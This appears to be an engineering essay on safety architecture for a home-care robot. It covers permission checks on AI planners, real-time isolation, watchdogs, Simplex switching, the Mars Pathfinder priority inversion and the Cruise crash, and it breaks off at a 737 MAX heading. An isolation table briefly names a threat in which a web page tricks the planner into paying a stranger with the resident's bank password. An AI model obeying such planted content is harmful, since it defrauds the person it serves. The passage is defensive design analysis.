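After a false alarm at night, the resident says, "Don't ring my daughter." She may mean only tonight, on any night, or at any time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *CRAFT* and call it the reach of a correction. In their example, a robot puts a glass beside a laptop near the edge of a table, and the person says, "Not there." The person may think the glass is too close to the laptop or too close to the edge, and the two explanations lead to different placements once the laptop has moved.

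Part of their answer is to divide authority. Planning and learning components can only propose actions, such as moving an object, waiting, looking again or asking for help. Only a supervisor can start actions, and it also controls deadlines and cancellation. Separate verifiers judge the results. Explicitly declared rules apply to every component, and no learned proposal can relax them. The robot could learn from "Don't ring my daughter" to keep trivial news until morning, but not to ignore the declared rule about unanswered falls, which the resident would have to change herself.

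The verifiers report separately whether the movement worked, whether the action was acceptable and whether the whole task succeeded. Each answer can be true, false or unknown. Separate answers would matter for phone calls too. If the daughter doesn't pick up, the call has failed, but nobody has said it was unwelcome. A robot that learned from a single "failure" signal might conclude that it shouldn't call her.

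Zhang and colleagues also deduct half a point for each question in their tests, where an acceptable action earns one point and an unacceptable one loses a point, with at most three questions in 36 scored decisions. An action that is acceptable with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average. If asking always leads to an acceptable action, it earns half a point after the deduction, so the robot should ask whenever *p* is below 75%. This calculation ignores what the robot may learn from an answer for later decisions.

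Such a price limits trivial questions, such as where to put cups, but it is unsuitable for emergencies. Astra passed 10 tasks when ElMallah and colleagues showed it what each action cost, compared with 12 when they didn't. In one task with the costs shown, it left the laundry in the dryer and described notifying the resident as "the best inexpensive option". The lower score may be due to chance, since Astra attempted each task only once with the costs shown. Even so, questions after a suspected fall shouldn't come out of the same budget as questions about cups.

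All the evidence for CRAFT comes from simulations with generated requirements and simulated feedback. The supervisor is a limited prototype, and the main studies tested only the decisions. These studies therefore provide evidence about learning from corrections, but hardly any about whether this division of authority prevents harm.

### Permission checks and the motor loop

A separate program can check each action before the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sits between the agent and the robot. It can allow a request, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a person for a decision. For example, it may allow a grasp but reduce its force and speed because people are in the room.

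In 1,000 simulated trials, the program blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised requests and none of the authorised ones. Two simpler filters, which checked requests only before execution, performed equally well. Qin and colleagues' program also monitored actions in progress, and it detected 61% of the violations that arose during execution. It detected a person coming too close in only 25% of cases, because it watched for people only in the settings for shared spaces. These rates mostly reflect sensitivity values that Qin and colleagues chose, so they are little help in predicting how real sensors would perform. The trials do show that a program can check requests almost perfectly and still fail to react when the resident approaches the moving arm.

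The check itself took less than a microsecond in simulation. On a real robot, the request also has to travel between programs, which Qin and colleagues estimate adds 100 to 500 microseconds per call.

| Loop or action | Time available | Share used by one 500-microsecond check |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control at 1 kHz | 1 ms | 50% |
| Touch sensing at 100 Hz | 10 ms | 5% |
| Obstacle loop at 50 Hz | 20 ms | 2.5% |
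| Call after a fall | About 2 minutes | Less than 0.001% |

Two such checks in a row would use up the motor loop's entire period. Qin and colleagues accept that external checks are unsuitable for servo control at sub-millisecond rates and for reflexive collision avoidance, and recommend hardware interlocks or limits in the controller for these cases. They claim that the delay is orders of magnitude shorter than typical control periods. This is true of the computation time, but not of the message time when the loop runs at 1 kHz.

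The home robot can avoid the problem by checking for permission once per skill. Before the arm reaches for a cup, the external program approves the movement for the next ten seconds, up to a maximum speed and force. The motor controller then enforces those limits every millisecond without another check. If someone approaches, the obstacle reflex can stop the arm because it has had permission to do so from the start.

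The checking program can also crash, in which case Qin and colleagues' design halts all actions. This is sensible for driving and spending money, but it would also block the 3 a.m. call about the fall. The fall routine therefore needs to store its own permission, so that a crash elsewhere can't stop the call.

Approval by a person also has limits. In another test, the program blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but the approvals were generated at random. The test shows that the gate works, but not how well a person would decide, such as a daughter whose phone wakes her at three in the morning.

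### Escalation in reviews of care robots

Most existing care systems leave action to people. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) reviewed 93 systems for monitoring or assisting people remotely. In 67 of them (72%), the system analyses data, raises alerts or makes recommendations, and people decide what to do. Another 22 can prepare, trigger or carry out care actions, eight of them without immediate confirmation from a person. Only four of the 93 systems were in sustained use, all among the 67 that leave action to people.

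Robots in the review had more authority than other systems. Nine of 16 could prepare or carry out care actions, compared with 13 of 77 systems without a robot body. But none of the robots had reached sustained use. Ragusa and colleagues suggest that systems may be easier to deploy when people make the final decision, though they caution that their data can't show cause and effect.

A system that only alerts people ranks near the bottom of their scale, because somebody else makes the care decision. But the resident may find an unwanted message to her family more intrusive than a robot that hands her a glass of water without asking. For 20 of the 67 systems in this group, and 24 of all 93, the reviewers found either no mechanism for controlling the system's decisions or too little information to judge. Some of these systems may have had safeguards that the publications didn't describe.

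ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, is in commercial use with narrower powers. It starts conversations and gives reminders, but its makers don't intend it to detect or manage a decline in health. It can produce a weekly report, which the user can choose to share with a clinician. Under this arrangement, the home robot's resident would control what the nurse learns about her meals. If she stopped eating and also stopped sharing the report, the nurse wouldn't learn about the problem from it.

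Qiu, Liu and Hao looked at care robots that use language models and similar general-purpose models. They found that few studies report how often the robot called on a caregiver, or under what conditions a caregiver should step in. They credit one study with openly reporting that its robot had no confident interpretation for 47% of the user intents it logged, and gave a fallback response instead. If the robot had messaged the family each time, the messages would have been useless within a day.

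Designers therefore have little published data to replace the assumed rates in the fall calculation. A trial could collect this data by logging every alarm, question and call, along with what actually happened. Qiu and colleagues also want care teams to specify who reviews the information, when the robot escalates and who is responsible afterwards. For the home robot, that includes deciding who answers the phone when the daughter is on a plane, and how long it should ring before the fall routine tries the next number.

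## Isolating the loops in hardware and software

The fall routine is allowed to call an ambulance, but it cannot do so if the planner is using all the processor's time, or if a crash in the mapping program also ends the phone program. Isolation keeps a fault in one loop from affecting the others. There are five kinds, and each prevents a different failure.

| Kind | What it keeps apart | Failure it prevents on the home robot |
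|---|---|---|
| Time | Use of processors and data links | The nightly summary occupies the processor for two seconds, and the obstacle loop misses 100 runs |
| Memory | The data each program can change | A bug in the planner overwrites the obstacle loop's speed limit |
| Faults | Crashes and restarts | The mapping program crashes, and the fall routine stops with it |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys | A web page tricks the planner into paying a stranger with the resident's bank password |
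| Information | What one loop can read from another | The shopping program sends the resident's medical notes to the supermarket |

A system can have one kind of isolation without the others. Most operating systems run each program as a process with its own memory, so the planner can't overwrite the obstacle loop's data, but the two still compete for the processor. Running them on separate computers removes that competition. If both computers store the phone password, however, an attacker who takes over the planner can still place calls. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stolen credentials are a physical danger in a robot because they can give access to the motors. It recommends that programs authenticate their messages and reject old ones that someone has recorded and resent.

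### Sharing one processor

A real-time operating system can give each task a fixed priority. It then always runs the highest-priority task that is ready, interrupting lower-priority tasks if necessary. For example, three of the home robot's loops might share a processor with less urgent programs.

| Task, highest priority first | Runs every | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 1 ms | 0.2 ms |
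| Touch sensing | 10 ms | 1 ms |
| Obstacle loop | 20 ms | 4 ms |

Together they use half the processor's time. A standard formula gives the longest time *R* that a task can take from the moment it is ready until it finishes:

*R* = *C* + *B* + Σ ⌈*R*/*T*<sub>*j*</sub>⌉ *C*<sub>*j*</sub>

*C* is the task's own computing time, and *B* is the longest time that a lower-priority task can delay it. The sum covers every higher-priority task *j*, with period *T*<sub>*j*</sub> and computing time *C*<sub>*j*</sub>. The brackets round the number of runs of each task up to a whole number. *R* appears on both sides, so engineers start with a low value and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. For the obstacle loop with *B* = 0, *R* is 6.4 ms, well within the loop's period of 20 ms.

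The sum leaves out the planner because it has a lower priority and can run for any length of time without delaying the obstacle loop. The calculation is reliable only if the computing times are accurate. If the processor overheats and slows to a third of its speed, the three tasks need 150% of the available time and the obstacle loop misses its deadlines.

A separate small processor for motors and obstacle sensing makes their timing easier to predict, because few programs run on it. It also keeps working when the main computer crashes. However, it adds another component to the robot, and the link between the two computers can fail. For a robot that moves among people, the separate processor is probably worth it.

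### The Mars Pathfinder resets

Giving urgent tasks a higher priority doesn't guarantee that they run first. The classic example is NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander, which reached Mars on 4 July 1997. One processor ran all the lander's tasks under a real-time operating system, and after the landing the computer began to reset itself.

*A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999), an interview with the engineer responsible for the flight software, explains the cause in its introduction. The tasks shared a lock, which only one task could hold at a time. The failure went as follows:

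1. A low-priority task, such as the one that collected weather data, took the lock.
2. A high-priority task that managed the data bus became ready and needed the same lock. It had to wait until the weather task released it.
3. A medium-priority task, such as communications, became ready. It didn't need the lock, and it outranked the weather task, so the operating system interrupted the weather task to run it.
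4. The weather task couldn't release the lock because it wasn't running. The high-priority task was now waiting for the medium-priority one to finish.
5. The high-priority task missed its deadline, and a watchdog reset the whole computer.

This is called priority inversion, because a medium-priority task in effect outranks a high-priority one. Newspapers reported that the computer was trying to do too many things at once. More spare capacity would have made the failure rarer but wouldn't have removed its cause.

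The engineers reproduced the fault on a duplicate system in the laboratory, then changed a default setting on the spacecraft, about 160 million km away, to turn on priority inheritance for its locks. With priority inheritance, a task holding a lock that a more urgent task needs temporarily runs at the more urgent task's priority. Communications could then no longer interrupt the weather task while a more urgent task was waiting for its lock. Schneider (1998), in *Re: What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, traces this solution to a paper co-written by Lui Sha and Ragunathan Rajkumar.

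On the home robot, a logging program might lock the table of distances for 2 ms while the obstacle loop is waiting for it. With priority inheritance, *B* is 2 ms and the obstacle loop finishes within 8.8 ms. Without priority inheritance, a medium-priority image upload that needs 300 ms of computing could run before the logging program releases the table. *B* would then be 302 ms, and the loop could take about 438 ms, more than the 383 ms the robot had when the person stepped out of the doorway.

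Accounts of the Pathfinder resets differ. Jones (1997), in *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, dates the first resets to a few days into the mission, while Dr. Dobb's gives 27 September. Jones is probably closer to the truth because he wrote in the year of the mission. He also writes that each reset lost data, whereas Dr. Dobb's reports that the data already collected survived but the rest of the day's activities had to wait until the next day.

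The engineers had known about priority inversion from the start and had planned for it, but it still occurred. Their watchdog limited the damage by restarting everything, which was tolerable for a stationary lander. A home robot carrying soup should instead brake, hold the pan and restart only the failed program.

### Newest value or queue

Loops that exchange measurements can avoid many long waits by using a buffer that holds only the newest value, as Albus and Figure both did. In a queue, one delay also holds up every later message. If a detector produces ten results a second and the obstacle loop processes only eight, after one minute the loop is reading results that are 12 s old. With a newest-value buffer, the loop skips about every fifth result, and the results it reads are at most about 100 ms older than the detector's latest output.

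Each value needs a timestamp because even the newest one may be old. If the detector crashes, its last result stays in the buffer and may show an empty hall for hours. The obstacle loop can compare the timestamp with the current time and slow the robot when the age exceeds a limit, but this requires clocks that agree. If the camera's clock is 300 ms ahead of the obstacle loop's, an image 350 ms old appears to be 50 ms old.

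Newest-value buffers are dangerous for events that must each have an effect. For example, somebody may press "stop" on a screen 5 ms before a routine message reports that the battery is full. If both use the same buffer, the second message overwrites the stop request before any loop has read it. Stop requests therefore need a state that stays set until somebody resets it, and payments and phone calls need a queue in which every request has its own number.

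### Watchdogs, leases and misleading signals

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a fallback when an expected liveness signal, such as one of Spot's check-ins, doesn't arrive. It matters a great deal which part of the program sends the signal.

Consider the home robot's task monitor, which checks whether an errand is making progress and stops the robot if it has been pushing at the same door for a minute. A programmer might put the liveness signal in a separate thread, an activity that runs alongside the checks:

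```
thread 1: repeat: read progress; check it; stop the robot if necessary
thread 2: repeat: send "alive"; wait 100 ms
```

If thread 1 waits forever for a file, thread 2 goes on sending "alive" ten times a second. The watchdog stays satisfied while nobody checks the errand. (The client program for Spot's emergency stop has the same weakness by default.) The signal should come from the checks themselves:

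```
repeat:
    progress = newest progress report
    check it; stop the robot if necessary
    run = run + 1
    send "alive", run, time of the progress report
```

The watchdog now accepts a signal only if the run number has increased and the progress report is recent. If it didn't check the report's age, the monitor could keep checking the same old report forever and still appear healthy. The signal shows only that the monitor ran its check, not that the result was right.

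A watchdog on a language model needs a much longer timeout, since a model may take 20 s to answer even when it is working normally. For this reason, the planner shouldn't steer the base directly. On the home robot, a small driving program steers it under a lease that the program must keep renewing. If the lease lasts 200 ms and the program freezes just after a renewal, the base rolls another 10 cm at 0.5 m/s before the lease expires. The motor controller then brakes over another 12.5 cm.

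The motor controller has to measure the 200 ms itself, because a frozen program can't check whether its own lease has expired. Each lease also needs a higher number than the one before, so that if a second driving program takes over, the controller can reject a late command from the first by its old number. A watchdog that only restarted the driving program would not block these late commands.

### Simplex and the switching distance

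Lui Sha described the Simplex design in 2001 as a way to use software that is too complex to verify. An unverified controller, which could be a learned policy, runs the machine in normal conditions. A verified switch monitors the machine's state and changes to a much simpler, verified controller while recovery is still possible.

The simple controller doesn't need to be good at the task. On a wheeled robot, the learned policy might weave between chairs, while the verified controller only brakes in a straight line. The policy can be wrong in any way, provided it can't alter the switch's memory, use up the switch's processor time or send commands that bypass it. Simplex therefore depends on the kinds of isolation described above.

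"While recovery is still possible" has an exact meaning here. A robot that moves at speed *v* and brakes at *a* needs the distance *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If *t* is the time before braking begins, the switch must act while the free distance ahead is at least

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² travels 0.25 m while braking. The 50 ms delay in the table could consist of 10 ms for the sensor, up to 20 ms until the next check and 20 ms for the brakes to respond. The 1.05 s delay adds one second for a language model to decide. The last column assumes a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

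| Delay before braking | Robot rolls before braking | Robot brakes | Distance needed, fixed obstacle | Distance needed, approaching person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.30 m | 1.18 m |
| 1.05 s | 1.05 m | 0.25 m | 1.30 m | 3.78 m |

In a narrow kitchen, a switching distance of 1.30 m would leave the learned policy in control only a small part of the time. The robot can instead limit its speed to suit the free distance. With 1 m free and a fixed obstacle, it may drive at up to 1.90 m/s with a delay of 50 ms, but only 0.80 m/s with a delay of 1.05 s. A faster safety check makes the robot more useful as well as safer.

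The guarantee depends on its assumptions, including the value of the braking deceleration *a*. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the robot at only 1 m/s². A robot that began to switch 0.30 m from a cupboard would there hit it at about 0.7 m/s. Designers can use a pessimistic value for *a*, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary on dry floors, or have the robot measure its grip while driving, which adds another component to verify.

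*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* applies a similar condition to all local protection, which must detect a hazard and respond to it before the hazard becomes unrecoverable. Where braking is itself hazardous, as on a robot that balances, the verified controller has to do more and is harder to verify.

### PhyAgentOS and its five mechanisms

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses files to separate a language-model planner from robot hardware. The planner can't send raw commands to the motors. Instead, it writes a session, a readable record of the goal, the robot, the skill, the preconditions, the limits and a test for success. A supervisor in a separate process reads and checks the session, then starts the program that carries it out.

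Five mechanisms protect the robot along this route.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility preflight | Before the session gets access to the robot | Checks sensors, units of action, control rates and permissions, and rejects combinations that don't fit |
| Action bridges | When a skill issues an action | Convert coordinates, units and the order of joints for this robot |
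| SafetyGuard | Before each command or batch of commands | Checks workspace, speed, acceleration and duration, and rejects values that aren't numbers |
| Liveness monitoring | Throughout the session | Ends the session if the skill program, the policy or the robot's software falls silent |
| Local constraints on the robot | At the motors | Limit joints, force and speed, detect collisions and provide the emergency stop |

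The mechanisms catch different mistakes. If a policy gives a distance in centimetres and the arm takes metres, a target 30 cm away becomes 30 m. The bridge should convert the value, and if the bridge is misconfigured, SafetyGuard should detect that 30 m is outside the workspace. SafetyGuard would miss a confusion of 30 cm with 30 inches (76 cm) if both positions are within reach. The preflight might catch that error by comparing the declared units.

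Liveness monitoring also limits how long a batch of actions remains valid and revokes the authority of a component whose session has ended, so it works partly like a lease. Liu and colleagues treat the robot's local constraints as the final authority because they stay active when the programs above them or the connection fails. If SafetyGuard and the bridges run in one process, a crash stops both and leaves only the local constraints.

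TypeGo's kernel also sits between planners and the robot's body, but it mainly controls which task may use the legs. PhyAgentOS adds checks on the commands themselves. Its files make every handover easy to inspect afterwards, but they add delay because the supervisor polls for new sessions at intervals. If it polled once a second, a cancellation could wait a full second, so reactions within milliseconds have to stay on the robot.

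The evidence for the safety mechanisms is thin. Liu and colleagues name three measurements on real hardware but give no figures for any of them: how often the preflight rejects bad configurations, whether SafetyGuard catches forbidden actions, and how long an emergency stop takes. They list 19 robot platforms and mark six as tested. They describe a Franka arm as the main platform for handling objects, but list it as available only in simulation.

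The figures they do publish measure task completion. In 250 simulated kitchen runs, for example, checking failed attempts and sometimes continuing them raised one policy's success rate from 17.6% to 26.8%. This improvement is useful, but a system can complete more tasks without containing faults any better.

### Layers across cloud, edge and device

Different computers can also provide the isolation. Chen (2026), in *Rethinking AI Hardware*, proposes Tri-Spirit, which places three layers on different hardware:

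- The planning layer works over seconds to minutes, on a large language model in the cloud or on a powerful edge server, meaning a computer near the device.
- The reasoning layer works over milliseconds to seconds, on a smaller language model on the device.
- The reflex layer works within milliseconds on the device and uses fixed tables and rules without a language model.

Messages between layers have a priority and an expiry time. Each layer can keep running when the one above it is unreachable, so a home robot with this design could still brake and carry out simple requests during an internet failure, but it would lose its long-range planning until the connection returned.

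Chen tested the idea in a simulation with 2,000 artificial tasks and no hardware. Chen assumed average response times of 5.5 ms for a reflex, 155 ms for the model on the device and 1,920 ms for the cloud.

| Version | Average latency |
|---|---|
| All tasks in the cloud | 2,146 ms |
| All three layers | 523 ms |
| The same share of tasks per layer, assigned at random | 523 ms |
| Without the reflex layer | 601 ms |
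| Same routing, but never using the cloud | 93 ms |

The full design was 76% faster on average than the cloud alone, and 78% of the tasks could finish without a network. Chen acknowledges that most of the gain came from doing work on the device, so the gain is weak evidence for having three layers. Assigning tasks to layers at random was just as fast, because the average depends only on how many tasks go to each layer. It therefore can't show whether the urgent tasks reached the fast layer.

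The slowest tasks hardly improved. With all three layers, 95% of tasks finished within 2,274 ms, 8% less than the 2,474 ms for the cloud alone. Chen also notes that real delays have more extreme values than the simulation's bell-shaped distributions.

The routing rule also has a weakness when applied to physical systems. In the simulation, a task goes to the reflex layer only if it is both urgent and simple. An urgent task that is complex enough goes to the cloud, which is the slowest layer. If the resident stumbles against the robot while the robot is holding a kettle, the situation is complex, but the robot has to react within half a second. The reflex layer should make a simple, safe movement at once, and the slower layers can then decide what to do next.

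### Timing contracts

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes specifying each component's time limits explicitly and restricting the robot's actions when a limit is broken. It names five quantities, shown below with example values for the home robot moving at 0.5 m/s and using the simple distance sensor.

| Quantity | Limit | What the robot does if a component exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
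| Data age | 60 ms | Slows down, or stops if the data get much older |
| Monitor period | 20 ms | The watchdog on the obstacle loop brakes the base |
| Response latency, from event to braking | 100 ms | Lowers the maximum speed |
| Stopping time | 500 ms | Lowers the maximum speed and asks for maintenance |
| Command lifetime | 200 ms | The motor controller ignores the command and brakes |

The limits of 60 ms for data age, 20 ms until the next check and 20 ms for the brakes to respond add up to the response latency of 100 ms. The robot rolls 5 cm in that time and another 12.5 cm while braking.

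Now suppose somebody replaces the distance sensor with the camera, whose results are up to 400 ms old. Each program would still pass its own tests. The problem shows up when the contract is checked, because the data age is more than six times the limit and the response latency rises to 440 ms. To keep its own stopping distance at 17.5 cm, the robot must slow to about 0.3 m/s. Even then, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 22 cm more before the robot stops than with the original sensor.

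The contracts are a proposal, and the survey doesn't test them. It lists worst-case timing across models, networks, controllers and braking as an open research problem. For a language model in the cloud, a contract can only specify what happens when the answer is late, because it can't guarantee a response time.

### One battery, one camera, one network

Two isolated loops can still fail together if they depend on the same part. Suppose each of two obstacle sensors misses a person once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both miss once in a million cases. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a common cause, such as a dirty cover in front of both, they miss together about once in 20,000 cases, which is about fifty times as often. A third sensor behind the same cover would hardly lower that rate.

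When the arm lifts something heavy, its motors may draw so much current that the battery's voltage drops and both computers restart. A small second battery can keep the obstacle processor, the loudspeaker and the fall routine's phone running. Brakes that close without power protect the base while the computers restart. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends calculating the energy needed for a safe recovery before a task begins. A robot with enough charge to reach the bathroom but not to return could block the door.

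If the planner and the obstacle loop share one camera, steam from the kettle blinds both, so the planner's report that the kitchen is empty is not an independent check on the obstacle loop. A bumper or an ultrasonic sensor is less precise, but steam is unlikely to disable it too.

The fall routine's mobile connection helps when the home internet fails. But a power cut in the neighbourhood may take down the router at once and the nearest mobile mast some hours later. If the mobile operator announces that the mast's battery is running out, the robot could warn the resident and her daughter before it loses its last connection. A simpler backup would be a landline or a neighbour who checks in, since neither depends on the robot.

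Software can also be a shared part, since an update may install the same bug on two otherwise separate computers. Pathfinder carried two copies of its control software, and the engineers kept one original intact while they changed the other, so the lander always had a clean copy to start from. The home robot's manufacturer can likewise update one computer first and keep the old version on the other for a week, if the two versions can work together.

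Isolating the loops also reduces reliability. If the robot stops whenever any of eight liveness signals fails, and each fails by accident once every two months, the robot will stop needlessly about once a week. Only some failures should therefore trigger a stop. For example, the base should halt if the obstacle loop fails, but not if the recipe program fails.

### Testing the isolation

Two loops that look separate in a diagram can share a lock or a power supply that the diagram leaves out. Fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause failures, can reveal such links. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor bias, wrong timestamps, delays, network loss, low power, overheating and software failure among the faults to inject. Testers should record whether the system detects each fault, contains it and falls back properly. The home robot could start with the following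 tests, with its wheels off the floor until it passes.

| Test | How to run it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the planner | End its process while the robot is driving | The current movement ends within its approved limits; obstacle sensing and the fall routine continue |
| Freeze the driving program | Suspend it without ending it | The base begins to brake within 200 ms |
| Cut the network | Switch off the router, then repeat with messages delayed by 30 s | The robot drops tasks that need the cloud and can still call for help |
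| Overload the processor | Run programs that use all the processor time, memory and disk access they can get | The robot still begins to brake within 100 ms of an obstacle appearing |
| Repeat an old reading | Send the same distance again and again with its original timestamp | The robot slows down and then stops |
| Lower the voltage | Start the arm under full load with a nearly empty battery | The obstacle processor and the phone keep running |

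A system often handles a killed program more easily than a frozen one in tests. When a program is killed, the operating system closes its connections, and other programs notice at once. A frozen program leaves its connections open, so other programs can detect the failure only by missing liveness signals or an expired lease. Testers should also combine faults. For example, when the network fails, a planner that keeps repeating its request may overload the processor just when the robot depends on local control.

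Each test should measure the worst latency as well as the average. If a robot begins to brake after 50 ms in 999 trials and after 1.05 s in one, its average is 51 ms. At 1 m/s, a switching distance based on the average would be 0.30 m, but the robot needed 1.30 m in that one trial.

A few dozen trials will rarely catch such a case. If 3,000 independent trials all meet the deadline, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would miss it. For an obstacle loop that runs 50 times a second, one late run in 1,000 still means one every 20 s. The robot should therefore log the timing of every run. This gives 4.3 million measurements a day, including on days when the processor is hot and the nightly summary has started early. A longer delay may still occur later, so the switching distance should allow for more than the longest delay in the log.

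## Resuming after a stop and settling conflicts between loops

Loops that pass all their tests in isolation can still work against each other. Suppose the home robot's tidying routine puts the walking frame in the cupboard every evening, and the planner brings it back to the bed every morning. Both loops complete their tasks, but the resident has no frame if she gets up at night. A loop can also restart an old plan in a kitchen that has changed since the robot stopped. Two loops that correct the same error may correct it twice, then both react to the overshoot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this kind of failure non-compositional, because components that work individually, even verified ones, fail when combined if their assumptions don't match.

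The conflict over the frame is easy to settle by having one loop decide where the frame belongs and letting the others only send requests to that loop. Program code can also count how often the frame goes back and forth, and after three times the robot asks the resident where she wants it. Cases where each correction triggers another are harder to find, because delay can produce them even in a single loop.

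### Correcting an old error

Suppose the home robot is following a line down the hall and something pushes it 10 cm to the left. At each step, it corrects a fraction *k* of the error it saw *d* steps ago:

*e*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *e*<sub>*n*</sub> − *k*·*e*<sub>*n*−*d*</sub>

Here *e*<sub>*n*</sub> is the error at step *n*. The table shows the error in centimetres for *k* = 0.8, with negative numbers when the robot is to the right of the line.

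| Step | No delay | One step of delay | Two steps of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −32.0 |

With one step of delay, the robot swings from side to side but settles. With two steps, it measures the original 10 cm error three times before it detects any correction, so it steers 24 cm to the right instead of 10. Each later swing is larger than the last.

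Without delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the error shrinks for any *k* between 0 and 2. With one step of delay and *k* above 0.25, the swings change in size by a factor of √*k* per step, so *k* must be below 1. With two steps the limit is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. In general, the loop is stable if *k* is positive and

*k* < 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2))

With five steps of delay, the limit is down to 0.28.

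Because *d* counts steps, running a loop faster can make it unstable. If the delay is 300 ms and the loop corrects every 300 ms, *d* is 1 and *k* = 0.8 works. If an engineer doubles the rate without shortening the delay, *d* becomes 2, and the robot swings more and more widely unless the engineer also lowers *k*.

When two loops correct the same error, their corrections add up. Suppose a steering loop corrects 0.6 of the error at each step, and a navigation program that doesn't account for the steering loop corrects another 0.6. With one step of delay, either loop would settle on its own. Together they correct 1.2 of the error, which is over the limit of 1, so they don't settle even though neither program contains a mistake.

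The same arithmetic applies to software agents. Suppose the resident is 10 tins of soup short, and a shopping program orders 80% of the shortage every evening. If deliveries take three days, it orders 8 tins on Monday, 8 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday before the first ones arrive. A smaller *k* would help, but subtracting the tins already on order from the shortage is better. A driving program can likewise subtract the corrections it has commanded that don't yet show in its measurements. This works only if the earlier corrections happen. If the supermarket cancels an order without notice, the program will keep subtracting tins that will never arrive, so it should stop counting any delivery that hasn't come by a set date.

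### How far apart the rates should be

Designers often make an inner loop five to ten times faster than the loop around it. The two fast layers of Figure's Helix 02 differ in speed by a factor of five, and the control levels in Albus's vehicles differ by a factor of ten.

Suppose an inner loop removes half of the remaining error each time it runs. If it runs once for each command from the outer loop, half of the command remains to be carried out when the outer loop measures again. With five runs per command, 3% remains, and with ten, 0.1%, so the outer loop can treat its last command as complete. If the two loops run at rates that are too close, the outer loop measures a half-finished movement and corrects it a second time, which has much the same effect as a delay. The separately tuned loops that *Physical AI* warns about can destabilise each other in this way.

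The advice can fail because a loop can run at a high rate and still respond slowly. A motor loop that runs 1,000 times a second may still need 300 ms to raise a heavy pan, because the motors are already at full power. An outer loop that runs every 100 ms will send two more commands before the arm has carried out the first. Designers should therefore compare how long the loops take to settle under the heaviest load.

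The spacing also makes tall hierarchies slow. If there are five levels, each ten times slower than the one below, and the motor loop runs every 1 ms, the top level runs every 10 s. An event that only the top level can interpret may wait that long.

Running loops at widely separated timescales gives no protection when a fast loop can do irreversible harm before a slower one has assessed the situation, as in the Cruise crash of October 2023. It also gives little protection when two controllers move the same part in parallel, as the pilots and an automatic function did in the Boeing 737 MAX.

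### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines their timelines and draws safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope.

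| Time after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi is moving at 30 km/h; its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the taxi is still moving |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
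| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

The taxi braked late but did stop. The slower software that chose its next action then relied on false information. Just before the impact, the taxi's lidar could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, so the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. After a frontal collision, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but the software treated this as a side collision and told it to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place.

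Exponent calls the false side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. Like Uber's car in Tempe, the taxi had lost track of a person it had detected well in advance, in this case for more than half a minute. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. A check for mechanical trouble finally stopped the taxi. Koopman notes that without this check, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

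The second movement began a twentieth of a second after the taxi stopped, too soon for anyone to have authorised it. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least an override from remote assistance before it moved again. He also argues that the position of everyone nearby, including anyone who might be under the vehicle, should be known before it moves.

A remote operator might still have made the wrong decision. The first clip the taxi sent lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. According to Cruise's interview notes, one operator saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview the operators to confirm this. Remote staff should therefore be able to keep a taxi stationary on suspicion alone, but release it only when they can account for the person it hit. If they can't, somebody at the scene should decide. Emergency responders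 were there about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the taxi in place.

The main objection to a hold is that stationary taxis block streets. Cruise had already been criticized for this, which Koopman suggests may help to explain the design. But holds after contact with a possible pedestrian should be rare, since Cruise had recorded no earlier pedestrian injury in more than five million miles (eight million km). False alarms would add to the number, because the software treated any small object it hit as a possible person, and the published analysis gives no figure for how often that happened. Even so, blocking traffic for a few minutes to check under the car seems acceptable.

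### The trim function of the Boeing 737 MAX

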